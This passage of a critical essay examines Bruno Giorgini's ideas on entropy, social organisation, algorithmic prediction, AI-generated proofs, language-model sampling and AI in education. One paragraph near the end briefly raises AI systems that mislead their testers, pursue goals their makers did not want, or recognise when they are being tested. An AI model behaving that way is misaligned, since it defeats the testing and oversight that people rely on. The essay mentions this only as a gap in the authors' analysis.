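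Giorgini himself warns that disorganisation is not a concept of physics and that the link between entropy and disorder depends on scale. Freezing an organism arranges its molecules in a highly organised structure but stops all vital activity. He also reports an explanation by Francis Bailly, Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil of why life has become more complex on average. Nothing survives below a minimum level of complexity, but there is no maximum, so changes in both directions gradually raise the average, while bacteria stay simple and thrive. This explanation fits poorly with Giorgini's larger claim, because a drift away from a lower limit involves no learning.

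Quantum physics gives him even less support. Giorgini sees one duality, between place and link, running from particles and waves up to complex social systems. He points to non-locality, in which two particles of common origin behave as a single object however far apart they are, and writes that at this scale everything is connected. But contact with the surroundings usually destroys the observable effects of such links, and we can't infer from them how a company or a neighbourhood should organise itself.

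Giorgini comes close to making this objection when he warns that a theory uniting quantum physics and relativity would not by itself advance the understanding of life or consciousness. If so, it could hardly settle questions about society. He calls one section of the book "poetic prose" on the wave and the particle, and he devotes the conclusion to the limits of his thesis. The physics is harmless as an analogy and may suggest ideas. But the case for endocontributive organisation has to rest on how well such organisations work, and his university published little evidence about that.

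### A circular method

Giorgini admits that many people criticise the way he writes. He says that although he is an engineer, he has never been able to follow a plan step by step, even to assemble furniture. He works like some painters he knows, who add layer upon layer without an exact sketch. He keeps returning to the same ideas, but says his thought becomes more precise and more moderate each time. He warns readers that the book may seem repetitive. After the 2018 prize, he conceded that his books were hard to read and said he wanted to give readers a desire to work. Friends who read his drafts often tell him he cannot write something without having read a certain author, and the new reading sometimes forces him to rebuild the whole book.

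This openness to correction is attractive, but the method makes conclusions harder to test. A reader must first work out which premises a conclusion depends on, and these may be spread over several layers or several books. This can mislead even careful readers. Guillebaud had read the first book more than once, but in their exchange he attributed to Giorgini views that Giorgini said he did not hold.

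In his comments, Deprez supplies some of the missing definitions, including that of the episteme, which he calls a "paradigm of paradigms". Foucault distinguished three in Western history. Renaissance thinkers reasoned by resemblance, so walnuts seemed a sensible remedy for headaches because they look like brains. The classical age classified things in tables. The modern age, from Kant onwards, put history at the centre and made human beings an object of study. Deprez notes that Foucault later restricted the idea to the sciences because its breadth had made it vague. He still thinks Giorgini is fully entitled to apply it to the coming age, since the analysis of endocontributive systems began in the sciences.

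Deprez had already written a book with Giorgini, so this is a friendly opinion. Deprez also defends only the narrow use of the term, whereas Giorgini extends his episteme from the sciences to social organisation and finds signs of it in a growing rejection of hierarchy in every field. Foucault had retreated from that broad sense. The timing is also a problem, because Giorgini is announcing a new episteme from the inside, before it has fully arrived, while Foucault identified his three by looking back over centuries of texts. On Deprez's own account, an episteme shapes what people know mostly without their noticing.

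## Artificial intelligence, truth and education, 2021 to 2025

In 2021, the year of *La révolution contributive*, Giorgini also published *Vers une civilisation de l'algorithme ?*, a book about artificial intelligence written with Thierry Magnin, a priest and physicist. They did the research within a Lille Catholic University chair on science, technoscience and faith. The Brazilian edition, published a year later, omitted the question mark from the title.

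*Entrando na civilização de algoritmos* (Giorgini and Magnin, 2022), the Brazilian edition, defines "algorithmic civilisation" as a society in which people accept something as true or just because learning machines have revealed it through statistics, and no longer because it has been demonstrated. Giorgini and Magnin chose the word "civilisation" for its force. They start from an old dictionary definition of the word as the opinions and customs that arise from the interplay of industry, religion, the fine arts and science. They argue that digital technology is now changing this whole combination.

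### From causes to correlations

Scientists can describe some systems with equations and solve them, but a living organism or an economy has too many interacting parts for this method. Learning systems instead use correlations in large amounts of data to forecast how such a system will develop. They do not identify the mechanism, so scientists get a prediction without knowing why it should be right.

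Giorgini and Magnin see this as a break with the way scientists have worked. A scientist's truths may be provisional, but hypotheses, theories and critical experiments support them. The computer was an assistant as long as researchers used it to test their own ideas about causes. In Giorgini and Magnin's image, it becomes the pilot when it leads researchers to results they could not have conceived without it and understand less and less.

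Their medical examples are diseases linked to gut bacteria, and CRISPR, a method of editing genes. In a hypothetical case of the first, a program learns from thousands of patients that a certain mix of bacteria goes with a certain disease. This correlation is enough for prediction, so a doctor can use it to decide whom to examine more closely. But treatment usually requires some knowledge of causes, and the bacteria may cause the disease, result from it or accompany a poor diet that causes both, so the doctor still doesn't know whether to change them.

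Giorgini and Magnin think that a similar change is already well under way in economic and social life. Machine predictions would eventually replace what science has established. Chris Anderson, then editor of the American magazine *Wired*, had already welcomed the idea of science without theories in 2008, when he announced that correlation was replacing causation. Giorgini and Magnin see a risk as well as an opportunity.

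The step from "predicted" to "true" is the weakest in the argument. Medicine relied on unexplained regularities long before computers. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody knew how it worked until the 1970s, but doctors could see that it relieved pain and fever. Scientists also check a learning system's predictions against evidence. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, convinced biologists in 2020 because its predictions matched structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. It did not explain how a protein folds, so Giorgini and Magnin are right about the missing causes, but biologists still relied on experiments to judge its predictions.

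### Proofs written by machines

Mathematics is a harder case for them, because AI now produces demonstrations. The AI company Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that it published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that September, and that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy this equation when n is a whole number greater than 2:

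aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

A statistical approach would try billions of combinations, find no solution and conclude that there probably isn't one. This could never rule out a solution among larger numbers, whereas a valid proof does. A computer-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. If one step fails, the program rejects the proof, however plausible it looks.

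Language models learn from statistical patterns, and they may find a promising step in much the way Giorgini and Magnin describe. But how someone finds an argument does not affect whether it is valid. In mathematics, at least, more capable AI has led to more demonstration, and the claim that statistics would replace it is wrong.

Giorgini and Magnin's concern about understanding still holds. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true without showing why. This matters little for Fermat's Last Theorem, because specialists have studied Andrew Wiles's proof since he completed it in the 1990s. But if machines prove something new in a million lines of formal text, mathematicians may be certain that it is true and still be unable to explain it. Giorgini and Magnin did not predict this outcome, but it ought to trouble them almost as much.

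Their claim is strongest where neither a proof checker nor a laboratory can settle a question, especially one about justice. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan because people with similar records often failed to repay. The applicant never gets the money, so cannot show that the prediction was wrong. The bank learns only about the people it accepted, and the refusal stands as if it had been proved right. Since 2018, European data protection law has restricted such decisions when software alone makes them, so society still asks for reasons. But a clerk who approves every score without looking at it can defeat the purpose of the rule.

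### Control without understanding

Giorgini and Magnin argue that people who cannot understand a machine may also lose control of it. As a symbol of this, they use the victory of AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, over a world champion at the board game Go. They admit that little was at stake in the game, but ask what control people will have over driverless cars or medical diagnoses once they can no longer know all the mechanisms involved.

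They attribute the victory to the machine taking in more combinations than its opponent and calculating faster and more accurately. This understates what AlphaGo did. Go has far too many possible positions for calculation alone, and AlphaGo relied on neural networks that had learned which moves looked promising from human games and from playing against itself. This learned judgement makes such systems hard to supervise, more than their speed does, because nobody wrote down the rules behind it.

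Still, people can control much that they do not understand. A hospital can test a diagnostic program on past cases whose outcomes it knows, restrict it to giving advice, and withdraw it if errors rise, all without access to the program's inner workings. These measures become weaker, and opacity becomes a serious problem, when the program is used on patients unlike those in the test or when a system acts faster than people can follow, as a driverless car does.

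### The human being as co-creator

Giorgini and Magnin's response is theological but not hostile to technology. They draw on the biblical idea that God made human beings in his image, as co-creators. Magnin (2024) supports this idea in *Quelques repères de la pensée sociale chrétienne devant la révolution numérique* with a theology of "continuous creation". On this view, creation is still going on and includes human influence on nature and on humanity's own evolution. Building intelligent machines can therefore be a proper use of human gifts.

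The idea of co-creation can be used to justify technologies more easily than to limit them, since a transhumanist could also describe redesigning the human body as co-creation. Giorgini rejects transhumanism, so he needs a further principle to decide which creations respect the human being. He and Magnin look for it in the Covenant, the biblical bond between God and humanity, which they treat as the source of all ethical judgement. They also use the temptations of Christ to discuss how technology relates to evil.

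They draw on two French thinkers with opposing views. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist, hoped that human minds would grow together into a "noosphere", a layer of shared thought around the Earth. Jacques Ellul, a Protestant, was a fierce critic of technological society.

Magnin's own article emphasizes human dignity more. He argues that digital technoscience reduces people to machines, while recent work in the life sciences shows how biology, the mind and spiritual practice affect one another. He relates these findings to the Christian view of a person as body, soul and spirit, and concludes that human and artificial intelligence differ fundamentally. The biology may well show that a person is unlike a computer program, but it cannot show why people have dignity, since someone too ill for any spiritual practice has just as much of it.

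Giorgini and Magnin base their practical framework on integral ecology, Pope Francis's 2015 teaching, which treats damage to nature and harm to the poor as parts of one crisis. They want to move from a defensive to a "proactive" ethics, and they propose seven ethical foundations for digital technoscience that also draw on Christian social thought. Márcio Fabri dos Anjos, the bioethicist who introduces the Brazilian edition, says their purpose is to defend and promote human life and its environment.

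Dos Anjos thinks that people of other faiths and non-believers could adopt this approach. Giorgini and Magnin also expect to interest non-Christian readers, because they regard Western agnostic humanism as a secular form of the Christian view of the human being. That may produce agreement about dignity, but a reader who does not believe in the Covenant would still need another reason to accept judgements that depend on it.

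### The most probable behaviour

In *La révolution contributive*, published by ISTE, Giorgini criticises AI more for its effect on behaviour than for its effect on truth. He recalls that the futurologists Alvin and Heidi Toffler expected technology to break up mass society and make cultures more diverse. He sees some progress towards this, but thinks it is still far off. He extends his charge of "entropisation" to AI, which he thinks steers people towards the most probable behaviour, even in what they buy. He cites the biologist Maël Montévil, who speaks of a "sterilisation" of human activities to fit what algorithms can handle.

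For language models, which came into wide use after he wrote this, part of the claim is almost literally true. Such a model writes by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then choosing among them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the likeliest candidates. At temperature T, the model raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

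new probability ∝ p^(1/T)

Suppose a language model is choosing among three words with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, so the rarest word almost disappears. If millions of people let such a model draft their letters, their prose may well grow more alike.

A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect, however, and users can ask for something unusual. The most likely next word is also not the same as the most likely human behaviour. An online shop's recommendations may make each customer more predictable while showing different customers different goods, which would narrow individual lives without making everyone the same. Giorgini doesn't separate these two effects or measure either.

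### Talks in 2024 and a book on education

On 22 February 2024 Giorgini was due to lecture in Valenciennes on how to combine innovation and ethics in AI. In its announcement, Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France mentioned concerns about jobs, privacy and security and promised an analysis of "legitimate fears", but also called AI an indispensable tool in fields such as the media, education and art.

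His title for a talk that October was more dramatic. The talk was scheduled for the closing conference of the chair in which he and Magnin had worked (Université Catholique de Lille, 2024). The programme, *Sciences, technosciences et foi, à l’heure de l’écologie intégrale* (Université Catholique de Lille, 2024), lists it as a Christian view of AI, *superpuissance numérique* and "a challenge without precedent". *Superpuissance numérique* could mean enormous computing power or a power that dominates others by digital means. The English programme, *Sciences, Technosciences and Faith in the Era of Integral Ecology* (Lille Catholic University, 2024), translates it as "computer hyperpower", which suggests the first meaning.

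Mathieu Guillermin, the next speaker on the French programme, had chosen to discuss what it means to say that a computer can or cannot do something, a question that Giorgini's argument also raises. The question soon became practical for teachers, because a chatbot could do much of their students' homework.

Giorgini, Blondelle and Scauflaire (2025) discuss teaching in *Intelligence artificielle et éducation*, a short book that the Paris publisher Hermann brought out in September 2025. Patrick Scauflaire had succeeded Giorgini as president-rector. The three consider AI's benefits undeniable and believe that it is causing a revolution in civilisation, and even in what it means to be human, and that this revolution produces "techno-fascination".

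In 2021 Giorgini used a harsher word, "technolatry", for the tendency to idolise technology. Fascination is milder and probably more common, since a teacher can be fascinated by a chatbot without idolising it. Dos Anjos, introducing the earlier book, compared the fascination of technology to that of magic, which changes once people see or imagine what happens backstage. If he is right, showing students how a language model generates text would be a sensible first lesson.

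AI presents education with what Giorgini and his colleagues call a double challenge. Students still have to learn how to think and act, but digital tools may force schools to reconsider how they pass on knowledge and even what learning is for. AI also changes teaching methods directly. It can help students investigate, simulate, experiment and create, and help teachers follow each student's progress and profile how they learn. For Giorgini and his colleagues, the guiding question for teachers is how to make the best use of AI while keeping education a process of "humanisation and emancipation". This aim rules out both a general ban on AI and the pursuit of efficiency alone.

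These aims can conflict. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay gets a competent text but skips the work that teaches people to write one. Teachers can therefore infer less from a good essay than they used to, and may have to follow the work as it develops or ask the student to defend it aloud. Giorgini and Magnin's worry about truth also applies in the classroom, where a student may have the right answer but be unable to explain why it is right.

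Profiling carries a different risk. A program that predicts which exercises suit a student may save weeks of frustration, but it may also keep giving easy work to someone who started badly, making its own prediction come true. Teachers who follow such a program without question would steer students towards probable outcomes, as Giorgini had warned in 2021.

### Risks he discusses and risks he leaves out

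Giorgini worries most about AI that works as intended, because people trust its predictions, adapt to its models and gradually stop using their own judgement. He and Magnin also mention threats to personal and collective freedom when learning machines direct finance or the production of modified living things.

Their preface and introduction do not discuss AI systems that mislead their testers or pursue goals their makers did not want. The loss of control they describe comes from complexity and could happen with a perfectly obedient machine. A system with unwanted goals would need other safeguards, because good test results are less reassuring if the system can recognise a test. The preface and introduction also do not mention deliberate misuse, such as criminals using AI to break into computer networks. The Valenciennes announcement includes security among the public's concerns but does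 not specify what kind.

The introduction mentions neither the electricity, water and minerals that AI consumes nor the companies that own it, which is more surprising because the authors rely on integral ecology. Guillebaud had told Giorgini in 2014 that he overlooked power. In the bank example, the refused applicant needs to know who chose the program and who profits from it, as well as how the program reached its prediction.
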